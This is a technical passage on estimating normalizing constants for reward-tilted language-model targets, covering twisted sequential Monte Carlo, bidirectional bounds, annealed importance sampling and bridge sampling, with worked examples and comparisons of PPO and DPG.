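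At the start of training, four samples measure a pass rate less accurately than 128. For a problem with a pass rate of 0.55, close to the base model's average on the test set, the typical relative error is 45% with four samples and 8% with 128. For a problem with a pass rate of 0.01, four samples contain no correct response 96% of the time, and 128 contain none 28% of the time. The four-sample estimate can improve as the policy learns. If the policy learns to solve this second problem 90% of the time and keeps correct answers in their original proportions to one another, the error falls to about 17%, against 88% for the fixed estimate from 128 samples. In practice, the policy's wording also changes, which adds noise to the weights of responses up to 1,024 tokens long.

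The comparison tested the trained models, and α-DPG has several features that hide errors in $Z$. The estimate is worst when all four responses fail, but the four pseudo-rewards are then equal and the baseline cancels them, so a better estimate of $Z$ would change nothing. When some responses succeed, the four-sample estimate itself limits extreme updates, because the average of the four weights is at least a quarter of the largest, so $u$ cannot exceed 4 until the policy moves away from the one that produced the samples.

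With an accurate $Z$, the cap does that job, but it also discards much of the extra accuracy on hard problems. At $\alpha = 0$, a correct response to a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 should have $u = 100$ at the start of training, but the cap reduces it to 11. The problem then gets about 0.11 of its proper weight, nearly three times the 0.04 it gets under the four-sample estimate. This gain is limited to hard problems, and the training set consisted of problems selected as solvable. With $\alpha$ near 1, the two versions should be almost indistinguishable, however accurate the estimates are.

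## Lower and upper bounds from twisted sequential Monte Carlo

All the methods so far complete a response before weighting it. If a response goes wrong at the third token, the model still writes the rest, and the result adds almost nothing to the estimate of $Z$. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) weights partial responses, so it can drop poor ones early and copy good ones. Zhao and colleagues used it to estimate $Z$ for language models, with a learned function that predicts how much reward a partial response will lead to. They also derived an upper bound on $\log Z$ that holds on average for any number of samples. The bound requires one exact sample from the target, which is easy to get for some targets and nearly impossible for others.

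### Weighting partial responses

SMC works on $N$ partial responses at once, known as particles. A twist function $\psi_t$ gives a positive score to the first $t$ tokens of a response, written $y_{1:t}$. Each step has three parts:

1. Extend every particle by one token drawn from a proposal $q$.
2. Give every particle the incremental weight

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{1:t-1})}{q(y_t\mid x, y_{1:t-1})}\cdot\frac{\psi_t(y_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(y_{1:t-1})}.$$

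3. Resample: draw $N$ new particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights.

The starting score $\psi_0$ is 1, and at the last token the true factor $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ takes the place of the twist. The estimate of $Z$ is the product of the average weights, as in the algorithm that Zhao and colleagues give:

$$\hat Z = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w_t^{(i)}\right).$$

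With one particle, the twists cancel from one step to the next, and the product is the ordinary importance weight of the whole response. With more particles, resampling changes how often each partial response appears. A particle's expected number of copies is its weight divided by the average weight. Multiplying the estimate by the average weight cancels that division, so $\hat Z$ remains unbiased whatever the twists are, although a bad twist increases its variance.

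The best twist is the average of the final factor over all the ways the base model might finish the response:

$$\psi_t^*(y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid y_{1:t}\right].$$

This is the partition function of the remaining text, and $\beta\log\psi_t^*$ is the soft optimal value of continuing from $y_{1:t}$. With these twists, the particles at each step approximate the target's marginal distribution over partial responses.

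The twist can also guide the choice of tokens. Zhao and colleagues show that the proposal with the least variable incremental weights picks each token in proportion to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})\,\psi_t(y_{1:t})$. The weight is then

$$w_t = \frac{\sum_{y_t}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})\,\psi_t(y_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(y_{1:t-1})},$$

which is the same whichever token comes up. The sum runs over the vocabulary, so it is cheap if a network outputs the twist for every possible next token at once. The last token is an exception, because the true reward may come from a separate model. There the proposal uses a learned approximation to the final factor, and the weight corrects for the difference.

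### A two-token example

Suppose responses have two tokens, each a or b, and the base model gives each token probability 1/2 at each step. The response aa has $e^{r/\beta} = 9$ and the other three responses have $e^{r/\beta} = 1$, so $Z = (9+1+1+1)/4 = 3$. The best twists after one token are $\psi_1^*(a) = (9+1)/2 = 5$ and $\psi_1^*(b) = 1$.

With two particles and the base model as the proposal, suppose the first tokens are a and b. The weights are 5 and 1, with an average of 3. After resampling, each particle starts with a with probability 5/6. Suppose both do, and the second tokens are a and b. The weights are then 9/5 and 1/5, with an average of 1, and the estimate is $3\times1 = 3$. If both second tokens had been a, the estimate would have been $3\times\tfrac95 = 5.4$.

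Over all possible runs with two particles:

| Method | Average $\hat Z$ | Relative variance of $\hat Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling from the base model | 3 | 0.67 |
| SMC, base-model proposal, best twists | 3 | 0.58 |
| SMC, base-model proposal, twists of a and b swapped | 3 | 1.91 |
| SMC, proposal guided by the best twists | 3 | 0 |

The swapped twists make SMC nearly three times as variable as importance sampling, because resampling discards the promising particles. When the best twists guide the proposal, the first weight is always 3 and the second is always 1, so every run gives an estimate of exactly 3.

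Resampling helps little when responses have two tokens but a great deal when they have many. In the earlier example from Chatterjee and Diaconis (0.7 against 0.5 for the first token), every reward is zero, so the best twist is 1 everywhere. Averaging the weights at each step gives $\hat Z$ a relative variance of $(1+0.16/N)^T - 1$, so an error of 10% takes about 1,600 particles for 100 tokens and 16,000 for 1,000 tokens. Weighting only whole responses takes about 280 million samples to reach the same error for 100 tokens. This comparison favors SMC because it uses the best twists, which nobody knows for a real reward.

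### Learning the twists

Zhao and colleagues train a network to approximate the best twists. Their method, contrastive twist learning, minimizes a separate KL divergence for each length $t$, from the target's distribution of partial responses to the one that the twists define. The gradient for raising the fit is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\nabla\log\psi_t(y_{1:t})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[\nabla\log\psi_t(y_{1:t})\big],$$

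where $\pi_t$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\psi_t$. Training therefore raises the score of partial responses that the target produces and lowers the score of those that the current twist favours. Both averages usually have to come from weighted samples, so the training depends on the same kind of estimate that it is meant to improve.

A policy trained to imitate the target does not supply usable twists. Picking the next token only requires comparing continuations of the same text, so the scores can be off by a different constant factor for each text. Resampling compares different texts, so these factors affect the result. When Zhao and colleagues resampled using scores from a policy trained with DPG, the forward-KL method, the bounds on $\log Z$ could be worse than without resampling.

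### A bound from each side

Because $\hat Z$ is unbiased, the average of $\log \hat Z$ is a lower bound on $\log Z$, by Jensen's inequality. Averaging $\log \hat Z$ over a different distribution of runs gives the upper bound.

Let $S$ stand for everything random in a run, meaning all the tokens and all the resampling choices, and let $P(S)$ be its probability. Define

$$P^*(S) = \frac{P(S)\,\hat Z(S)}{Z}.$$

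These values sum to 1 because the average of $\hat Z$ under $P$ is $Z$. So $P^*$ is also a distribution over runs, one that favours runs with high estimates. Rearranging the definition gives $\log\hat Z(S) = \log Z + \log\big(P^*(S)/P(S)\big)$, and averaging this under each distribution gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log\hat Z] = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*),$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[\log\hat Z] = \log Z + \mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P).$$

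Ordinary runs bound $\log Z$ from below, and runs from $P^*$ bound it from above. Each gap is a KL divergence between the distributions of the two kinds of run.

Sampling from $P^*$ requires one exact sample from the target. The algorithm puts this sample in a randomly chosen place among the $N$ particles, with its tokens fixed in advance. At every resampling step, the algorithm puts one copy of the sample in a new random place and fills the other $N-1$ places in the usual way, which may produce further copies. Zhao and colleagues prove that runs generated this way have exactly the distribution $P^*$.

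For simple importance sampling, which is SMC without resampling before the end, the proof is short. If the exact sample is equally likely to be in any of the $N$ places, the probability of drawing $y_1,\dots,y_N$ is

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \pi^*(y_j\mid x)\prod_{i\ne j}q(y_i\mid x) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^N q(y_i\mid x)\right)\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\frac{\pi^*(y_j\mid x)}{q(y_j\mid x)} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^N q(y_i\mid x)\right)\frac{\hat Z}{Z}.$$

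The upper bound is therefore the ordinary log-mean-exp estimate with one of its $N$ samples replaced by an exact target sample. For $N = 1$, its expected value is $\log Z + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,q)$, while the lower bound's is $\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

On the hard problem with $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.2$, where $\log Z$ is 0.906, base-model samples give these averages:

| Samples $N$ | Ordinary runs | Seeded runs |
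|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The seeded estimate is above the true value at every $N$, although at $N = 8$ it is about twice the true value. The upper side of the 2020 two-sided estimate averaged only 0.50 at $N = 8$, which is below the true value.

Single runs also give bounds that hold with high probability. Under $P^*$, the average of $1/\hat Z$ is $1/Z$, so by Markov's inequality a seeded run underestimates $\log Z$ by more than $b$ with probability at most $e^{-b}$. One ordinary run and one seeded run give a valid 95% interval, from the ordinary estimate of $\log Z$ minus 3.7 to the seeded estimate plus 3.7. This holds for any proposal and any twists, but the interval is only useful if the two estimates are close.

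The gap also measures how well SMC works as a sampler. Suppose we pick one response from a finished run with probability proportional to its final weight. Zhao and colleagues show that the KL divergence from this response's distribution to the target is at most the gap in the lower bound, and the divergence in the other direction is at most the gap in the upper bound.

### Bidirectional Monte Carlo

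This use of an exact sample comes from Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*. They wanted to estimate the marginal likelihood of a statistical model, which is the probability of the data averaged over the model's unknown quantities. It is also a partition function, with the prior distribution in place of the base model and the likelihood in place of $e^{r/\beta}$.

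An upper bound must account for regions that ordinary samples miss, and Grosse and colleagues use an exact sample as a hint about where those regions are.

The simplest upper bound uses only exact target samples. Since $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[1/w] = 1/Z$, the average of $1/w$ is an unbiased estimate of $1/Z$. The reciprocal of this average is the harmonic mean estimator, and its logarithm overestimates $\log Z$ on average. Grosse and colleagues confirmed that this estimator can be extremely poor, because it moves from the target to a very different distribution in one step. They instead used many small steps, running SMC or annealed importance sampling backwards from the exact sample. The version by Zhao and colleagues runs forwards, with the exact sample held fixed among ordinary particles.

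### Where exact target samples come from

Grosse and colleagues got their exact samples by drawing the unknown quantities from the prior and then simulating data from them. This gives the same joint distribution as drawing the data first and then the unknowns from their posterior, so the unknowns that produced the data are an exact posterior sample. This method works only for simulated data. Grosse and colleagues knew of no accurate upper bound for real data, and suggested testing estimators on simulated data that resemble it.

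The same trick works for language models when the target is the base model's text conditioned on an observation that one can also simulate. Zhao and colleagues used it for infilling, where a model writes the text between a given beginning and ending. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is then the base model's probability of the ending. They had the base model write 25 tokens and treated the last ten as the given ending, which makes the first 15 an exact target sample for that ending. This gives one sample for each ending, and the experimenter can't choose the ending.

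The other source is rejection sampling, which requires a known upper limit $M$ on the weights. It draws responses from the proposal, accepting each with probability $w/M$, until one is accepted. Accepted responses are exact target samples. The fraction accepted is $Z/M$, so the average number of attempts is $M/Z$.

For a checker with rewards of 0 or 1, $M$ is $e^{1/\beta}$. The hard problem then takes 60 attempts on average, rising to 100, or $1/p$, at $\beta = 0.05$. If a model never solves the problem in a practical number of attempts, there is no correct response to use as a seed.

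Rejection sampling usually does worse with a strong tilt towards a learned reward. In the earlier Gaussian example with $\lambda\sigma = 5$, suppose no response scores more than four standard deviations above the mean. If that limit is known, rejection sampling takes about 11,000 attempts. If the smallest limit that can be guaranteed is eight standard deviations, it takes about $10^{13}$, because $M$ grows by a factor of $e^{20}$ while $Z$ stays the same. Without a known limit, rejection sampling can't be used.

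Zhao and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they targeted text in proportion to $p(\text{toxic}\mid y)^{10}$ instead of $p(\text{toxic}\mid y)$, a tenfold increase in tilt strength. They could still train twists and generate text, but they had no exact samples and so no upper bound. The weights are still at most 1, so rejection sampling would be valid in principle, but it would take too many attempts.

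Rejection sampling also tends to be practical when the upper bound is least needed, because the fraction of responses kept estimates $Z/M$. Collecting 2,000 exact samples this way gives $\log Z$ to within about 0.02, without twists.

### Seeding with an approximate sample

It is tempting to replace the exact sample with a good approximate one, for example the response that an SMC run returns. The upper bound then loses its guarantee. If the seed comes from some distribution $\nu$ and $N = 1$, the estimate averages

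$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[\log w] = \log Z + \mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,q) - \mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

This is an upper bound only if $\nu$ is at least as far, in these divergences, from the proposal as from the target. Drawing the seed from the proposal itself gives the lower bound again.

Suppose that, on the hard problem, one draws eight base-model responses, picks one in proportion to its weight, and uses it as the seed alongside seven new responses. The seed is correct only 7% of the time, compared with 60% for an exact target sample. The "upper bound" then averages 0.41, while the true value is 0.906. Grosse and colleagues similarly warned that the harmonic mean can underestimate $Z$ if the approximate sampler misses an important region. The interval between the lower and upper bounds may look narrow because both bounds miss the same responses.

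### Bounds for toxic stories

Zhao and colleagues first tested the bounds on a rare event. The base model was TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and the prompt was "Once upon a time, there was a". The target kept only ten-token continuations that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, so $Z$ was the probability of such a continuation. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts, which suggests a $\log Z$ of roughly −12 or −13.

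They trained the twists with 1,000 particles per update for 5,000 updates. For each number of particles, they then averaged 20 runs, each with a different exact sample for the upper bound. The results depended on the proposal:

| Proposal | Without resampling | With resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Lower bound generally finds no toxic continuation | Bounds eventually close, with many particles |
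| Guided by the twists | Bounds close | Bounds close, with no clear gain or loss |

The twist-guided proposal required orders of magnitude fewer particles than resampling with the base model. Resampling has little to correct when the twists already guide the choice of tokens.

The failed lower bound is about −36 because Zhao and colleagues added $10^{-16}$ to every weight to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and $\log 10^{-16}$ is about −36.8. The upper bound without resampling fails less severely. If the seed is the only toxic continuation among $N$ base-model samples, the estimate is $-\log N$, which is −6.9 for 1,000 samples. It can't approach −12 until $N$ reaches the hundreds of thousands.

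These experiments show that sampling with learned twists can produce an event that the base model almost never produces. Training the twists was difficult because the initial twists contained no information about toxicity, and the network got no signal until a toxic continuation turned up by chance. Ten tokens is also very short compared with the thousands in current reasoning work.

### Measuring how far a policy is from its target

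When a policy $\pi$ is the proposal, the one-sample bounds above also measure how far $\pi$ is from its target $\pi^*$. The average of $\log w$ over policy samples is below $\log Z$ by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and its average over exact target samples is above $\log Z$ by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$. An error in the estimate of $\log Z$ raises one estimated divergence and lowers the other by the same amount, so their sum doesn't depend on $\log Z$.

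Zhao and colleagues compared policies trained with DPG, which minimizes the second divergence, and with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that here minimizes the first. They also measured the twist-guided proposal from contrastive learning, used as a policy without resampling. There were three tasks:

- Toxic stories: 20 tokens from TinyStories, weighted by the classifier's probability of toxicity.
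- One-star reviews: ten tokens from GPT-2 Medium after "I bought this", weighted by a classifier's probability of a one-star rating.
- Infilling: 15 tokens from TinyStories before a ten-token ending, averaged over 2,000 endings.

For the first two tasks, they estimated $\log Z$ from lower and upper bounds with 500 samples each, took the midpoints, and used the median for every method. Importance sampling gave bounds as tight as SMC's on the toxicity task, so they used importance sampling. They estimated the averages in the divergences from 2,000 policy samples and 2,000 exact target samples.

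| Task | Method | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| | DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| | Twist-guided proposal | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| One-star reviews | PPO | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| | DPG | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| | Twist-guided proposal | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Infilling | PPO | 19.37 | 14.07 |
| | DPG | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| | Twist-guided proposal | 23.93 | 8.87 |

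On toxic stories, PPO and DPG each did better on the divergence they were trained to minimize. The differences are larger than the reported 95% intervals, which were at most ±0.05 over five training runs. Errors in $\log Z$ don't affect either comparison, because all methods used the same value. On reviews, PPO did worse on both divergences, but its results varied a lot between runs, with intervals of ±0.31 and ±0.20.

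The gap is largest for infilling, where DPG could train on exact target samples while PPO learned only from its own responses. PPO's second divergence is nearly three times DPG's, which means PPO gives very low probability to many continuations that the target favours. Evaluating only the objective that PPO optimizes would have shown a much smaller difference, 19.37 against 13.27.

### How many particles are enough

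The bounds close as $N$ grows, but that alone doesn't give a usable number of particles. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, proved a guarantee for finite $N$. It depends on two quantities. The first, $C$, is the largest factor by which the target raises the base model's probability of any next token. The second, $D$, limits the chi-square divergence from the target's distribution of partial responses to the one defined by the twists. This divergence is the relative variance the importance weights would have if the twisted distribution were the proposal. With base-model proposals and $T$ steps, a response drawn from the final particles has a distribution within a total variation distance of

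$$T\sqrt{\frac{C(D+1)}{N}}$$

of the target. The guarantee covers average errors in the twists, where earlier theory required them to be accurate for every partial response.

For 64 tokens, $C = 2$ and perfect twists, about 820,000 particles are sufficient for a distance of 0.1, though fewer may be enough. Golowich and colleagues also proved that, even with perfect twists, SMC with base-model proposals can require a number of particles proportional to $\sqrt T$. They left the gap between $\sqrt T$ and $T^2$ open.

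Estimating $Z$ with perfect twists is less demanding than that guarantee suggests. Each incremental weight then averages 1 after the constant $Z$ is taken out, and never exceeds $C$, so the relative variance of $\hat Z$ is at most

$$\left(1+\frac{C-1}{N}\right)^T - 1.$$

For the same 64 tokens, about 6,400 particles keep the typical error within 10%. The required number grows only in proportion to the length.

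Imperfect twists are harder to handle. Golowich and colleagues studied all methods that decide which partial responses to keep without looking at later scores, including SMC. Even if the twists are always within a constant factor of their true values, such a method can fail on long responses unless its number of particles grows at least about as fast as $\log T/\log\log T$, where $T$ is the response length. No fixed number of particles is therefore enough for all lengths. The bound matters little in practice, though, because with the theorem's constant it requires only about one particle for 8,192 tokens.

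They tested the theory with the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. The base distribution was the model's output under one prompt and the target was its output under another, so both were easy to sample and the best twists were known exactly. With 32 particles, the sampling error grew as the twists became less accurate and, in a separate test with perfect twists, as the target moved further from the base model. With 2 to 128 particles, SMC beat importance sampling and best-of-$N$, which returns the highest-scoring of $N$ complete responses. Because $Z$ is exactly 1 in this task, it would also be a good test for estimates of $Z$, but the experiments measured only sampling error.

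Golowich and colleagues chose this task partly because bounds like those of Zhao and colleagues are guaranteed to be tight only if SMC is already accurate. A wide gap between the bounds could come from poor twists, too few particles or both. The bounds still give a valid range for $\log Z$, provided the seed is an exact sample from the target distribution.

On mathematics problems, greater accuracy in this sense did not always go with more correct answers. SMC with 32 particles and a 7-billion-parameter model scoring partial solutions was correct at least as often as best-of-32 on most problems in the MATH500 benchmark. But when Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply the scoring model separated good partial solutions from bad ones on ten of the problems, a larger chi-square divergence often went with more correct answers. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions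 more effectively but also lose some kinds of correct solution. This loss does little harm if one correct answer is enough, but an estimate of $Z$ must include all the correct solutions.

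## Annealed importance sampling and bridge sampling

Sequential Monte Carlo approaches the target one token at a time, while annealing works with whole responses and gradually raises the tilt strength. In the earlier Gaussian example, the target's typical rewards are five standard deviations above the base model's, so base-model samples almost never reach them. With 25 equal annealing steps, each step would have to cover only a fifth of a standard deviation.

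*Annealed Importance Sampling* (Neal, 1998) showed how to turn such a series of steps into an unbiased estimate of $Z$. Jarzynski had independently published essentially the same method in physics a year earlier. Bridge sampling can use the same intermediate distributions, but it pools samples from all of them and solves for their partition functions together.

### One chain and its weight

Choose tilt strengths $0 = \lambda_0 < \lambda_1 < \dots < \lambda_K = \lambda$, a ladder with $K$ rungs above the base model. Rung $k$ has the unnormalized probabilities

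$$f_k(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda_k r(x,y)},$$

which sum to $Z_k$, and the distribution $\pi_k = f_k/Z_k$. The bottom of the ladder is the base model, with $Z_0 = 1$, and the top is the target, with $Z_K = Z(x)$.

Each rung below the top also needs a move $T_k$, a random rule that changes one response into another and leaves $\pi_k$ invariant. This means that if the old response has distribution $\pi_k$, so does the new one. One run of the algorithm is a chain of responses:

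1. Draw $y_0$ from the base model and set $w = 1$.
2. For $k = 1, \dots, K$, multiply $w$ by $f_k(y_{k-1})/f_{k-1}(y_{k-1})$. Then, unless $k = K$, apply $T_k$ to $y_{k-1}$ to get $y_k$.
3. Return $w$.

The average of $w$ over independent chains is the estimate of $Z$. The base model's probabilities cancel in every factor, so the log weight is a sum of rewards along the chain:

$$\log w = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(\lambda_k-\lambda_{k-1})\,r(x,y_{k-1}).$$

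To see that the estimate is unbiased, let $w_k$ be the weight after $k$ multiplications. The claim is that for every function $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_k\,h(y_{k-1})\big] = \sum_y f_k(y)\,h(y).$$

For $k=1$ this is ordinary importance sampling from the base model. Suppose it holds for some $k$. The move $T_k$ leaves $\pi_k$ invariant, so it leaves the sum on the right unchanged, and $\mathbb{E}[w_k h(y_k)] = \sum_y f_k(y)h(y)$. Multiplying the weight by the next factor, $f_{k+1}(y_k)/f_k(y_k)$, replaces $f_k$ with $f_{k+1}$ in the sum, which proves the claim for $k+1$. Setting $k=K$ and $h=1$ gives $\mathbb{E}[w] = \sum_y f_K(y) = Z$.

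This argument holds even if $y_k$ does not have distribution $\pi_k$. The chain can lag far behind the rising tilt, and the weight corrects for this on average. Neal's proof compares the chain with a reversed one that starts from an exact target sample and goes down the ladder. The average of $\log w$ is $\log Z$ minus the KL divergence between the distributions of the two chains.

### Regenerating a suffix

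One usable move for text keeps the beginning of a response and lets the base model write a new ending. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt it from transition path sampling, a method for simulating rare changes in physical systems. Here is a version that can also replace the whole response. At rung $k$, the current response $y$ has $L$ tokens, including the one that ends it:

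1. Choose a cut $c$ uniformly from $0, 1, \dots, L-1$ and keep the first $c$ tokens.
2. Let the base model continue from there to the end, which gives a response $y'$ of $L'$ tokens.
3. Accept $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{\lambda_k\left(r(x,y')-r(x,y)\right)}\,\frac{L}{L'}\right),$$

and otherwise keep $y$.

Let $u$ be the beginning that both responses share, and $v$ and $v'$ the old and new endings. If $y$ has distribution $\pi_k$, the probability of starting at $y$, choosing this cut, writing $v'$ and accepting it is

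$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(u\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,u)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v'\mid x,u)}{Z_k}\,\min\left(\frac{e^{\lambda_k r(x,y)}}{L},\,\frac{e^{\lambda_k r(x,y')}}{L'}\right).$$

This expression is symmetric in $y$ and $y'$, so as much probability flows from $y$ to $y'$ as from $y'$ to $y$. This property, called detailed balance, ensures that the transition leaves $\pi_k$ unchanged.

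The factor $L/L'$ is needed because a cut at a given position is less likely in a longer response. Without it, the chain would settle on a distribution proportional to $\pi_k$ times the length, which would overweight longer responses. Dorman and colleagues omit the factor in their experiments, where every completion has exactly 100 tokens.

The move needs only rewards and lengths, so it works with any model that can continue a given text. However, it rarely changes the start of the response, because few cuts fall early enough to replace the first tokens, and those that do discard nearly all the text that earned the reward. In the Gaussian example with the full reward tilt, if the current response has the target's average reward, the chain accepts a completely new response from the base model about once in half a million proposals.

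### Twenty-five rungs

Suppose for now that mixing is perfect, so that each $y_k$ is an independent draw from $\pi_k$. The average log weight then has a simple geometric meaning. Differentiating $\log Z$ with respect to the tilt strength gives the average reward at that tilt, so

$$\log Z = \int_0^\lambda \mathbb{E}_{\lambda'}[r]\,d\lambda'.$$

Physicists call the use of this formula thermodynamic integration. The average of $\log w$ approximates the integral with a sum that uses the average reward at the lower end of each step. Average reward rises with the tilt, so the sum underestimates the integral.

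In the Gaussian example, with the base model's average reward set to zero, the curve is a straight line and the area under it is $(\lambda\sigma)^2/2 = 12.5$. With $K$ equal steps, the staircase misses an area of $12.5/K$. On average, one chain with $K = 25$ therefore underestimates $\log Z$ by 0.5, and one base-model sample, which is the case $K = 1$, underestimates it by 12.5.

The log weight is normally distributed here, with variance $25/K$, so the relative variance of the weight is $e^{25/K}-1$. The last column of the table counts all the responses in all the chains needed for a typical error of 10% in $Z$:

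| Rungs $K$ | Shortfall of average $\log w$ | Relative variance of $w$ | Responses for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | $7\times10^{10}$ | $7\times10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 2.5 | 147 | 74,000 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 4,300 |
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.28 | 2,800 |

Neal derives 25 as the best number of rungs for a problem like this one by minimizing $K e^{25/K}$, the relative amount of computation needed to estimate averages under the target. Estimating $Z$ itself takes computation proportional to $K(e^{25/K}-1)$, which keeps falling as rungs are added but stays above 58% of its value at 25 rungs. If the reward is a sum over many independent parts of a response, the number of rungs must grow in proportion to the number of parts, whereas the computation for plain importance sampling grows exponentially.

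### When the chain lags

At the opposite extreme, the moves never change $y_0$, so the weight is $w = e^{\lambda r(x,y_0)}$. The estimate is still unbiased, but even with 25 rungs it has the same variance as plain importance sampling.

Real moves fall somewhere between. Suppose that each move keeps 90% of the reward's distance from its new average and replaces the rest with fresh noise. The Gaussian example then gives:

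| Rungs | Moves per rung | Shortfall of average $\log w$ | Relative variance of $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 6.2 | 220,000 |
| 25 | 10 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| 250 | 1 | 0.9 | 5.2 |

With 250 rungs, a 10% error takes about 130,000 responses. That is about 30 times as many as with 25 rungs and perfect mixing, but far fewer than the $7\times10^{12}$ required for plain importance sampling. The last two rows use about the same number of moves, and spreading them over more rungs is slightly better. Neal found the same in tests on a six-dimensional normal distribution. Halving the number of moves per rung raised the relative variance from 1.12 to 2.18, and halving the number of rungs raised it to 2.72.

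Adding more intermediate distributions does not help if the chain can't reach part of the target. Neal's second test had two well-separated peaks, with the narrower one holding two thirds of the probability. Only 27 of 1,000 chains ended there, but their weights were large enough to bring the estimate within 3% of the true value. Doubling or quadrupling the number of intermediate distributions brought no more chains to the narrow peak. A run of only 100 chains would have had a 7% chance of missing it. Neal simulated that outcome using the first 100 chains that had ended in the wide peak, and got an estimate of 0.000228 with a standard error of 0.000020, when the true value was 0.000744.

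For text, the two peaks might be two ways of solving a problem that differ from the first sentence on. Halfway through annealing, a chain whose text follows one approach will rarely switch to the other by regenerating a suffix.

Annealing works even less well when rewards are 0 or 1, because the chain has no intermediate rewards to move through. On the hard problem with $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.2$, if each move proposes an entirely new response from the base model, a chain of 25 rungs involves 25 responses. In 78% of runs none of them is correct, and the estimate of $\log Z$ is 0, as it would be for 25 ordinary samples with no correct response. The average of $\log w$ is 0.30, while the log-mean-exp estimate from 25 ordinary samples averages 0.45 and the true value is 0.906. Annealing makes the estimate worse because a correct response adds to $\log w$ only from the rung where the chain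 finds it onward.

Dorman and colleagues also warn that gradual tilting does not work for pass/fail measures. They suggest tilting towards a smoother quantity that correlates with success.

### Complexity bounds

Guo, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation*, gave the first bounds on the cost of annealed importance sampling that hold at finite accuracy without assuming a single-peaked target. They first consider an idealized version in which the chain follows a continuous random motion in $d$-dimensional space while the target slowly changes. To estimate $Z$ within a relative error $\varepsilon$ with probability at least 3/4, it is enough to run this motion for a time

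$$T = \frac{32\,\mathcal{A}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The action $\mathcal{A}$ is the integral of the squared speed at which the distribution moves along the path from start to target, with distance measured by the Wasserstein-2 metric. The Wasserstein-2 distance between two distributions is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. For an algorithm with discrete steps, the dominant term in the number of gradient evaluations is of order $d\,s^2\mathcal{A}^2/\varepsilon^4$, up to logarithmic factors, where $s$ bounds how quickly the gradient of the log density can change.

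This setting does not carry over to text, because its moves follow the gradient of a smooth density and a distribution over token sequences has no such gradient. Even with a distance defined between texts, the action would be infinite. Suppose that raising the tilt by a small amount $\delta$ shifts a probability of about $c\delta$ between two responses a distance $D$ apart. The Wasserstein-2 distance covered is $D\sqrt{c\delta}$, so the speed is $D\sqrt{c/\delta}$, which grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks. In continuous space, probability can move a short way at each step. The time bound is therefore uninformative for language models, and a useful replacement would have to put an upper bound on the mixing time of a move such as suffix regeneration at each rung.

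The unbiasedness proof covers discrete states. *Annealed importance sampling for Ising models with mixed boundary conditions* (2022) and *The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (2026) both apply the method to networks of two-valued variables, where a move can change just one variable.

The guarantee can be weak even in continuous space. For a target with two equal normal peaks a distance $m$ apart, Guo and colleagues prove that the action of a common annealing path is at least of order $m^4e^{m^2/40}$. This doesn't prove that annealing takes that long, but annealed importance sampling did fail in their experiments. On a two-dimensional mixture of four normal distributions, it returned 0.204 of the true $Z$ on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.0008 between runs, because every run missed the same peaks.

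### Bridge sampling

Annealed importance sampling uses each chain to climb the ladder once. If samples from the target are available too, for example from a long run of moves at full tilt, there is another way to use them. For any positive function $\alpha(y)$,

$$Z = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda r(x,y)}\,\alpha(y)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\alpha(y)\big]},$$

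because the numerator is $\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r}\alpha$ and the denominator is the same sum divided by $Z$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary importance sampling from the base model, and $\alpha = e^{-\lambda r}$ gives the harmonic mean estimator. Bridge sampling chooses an $\alpha$ that is large where the two distributions overlap. With $N_0$ independent base-model samples and $N_1$ independent target samples, the choice with the smallest variance in large samples is

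$$\alpha(y) = \frac{1}{N_0 + N_1\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}/Z}.$$

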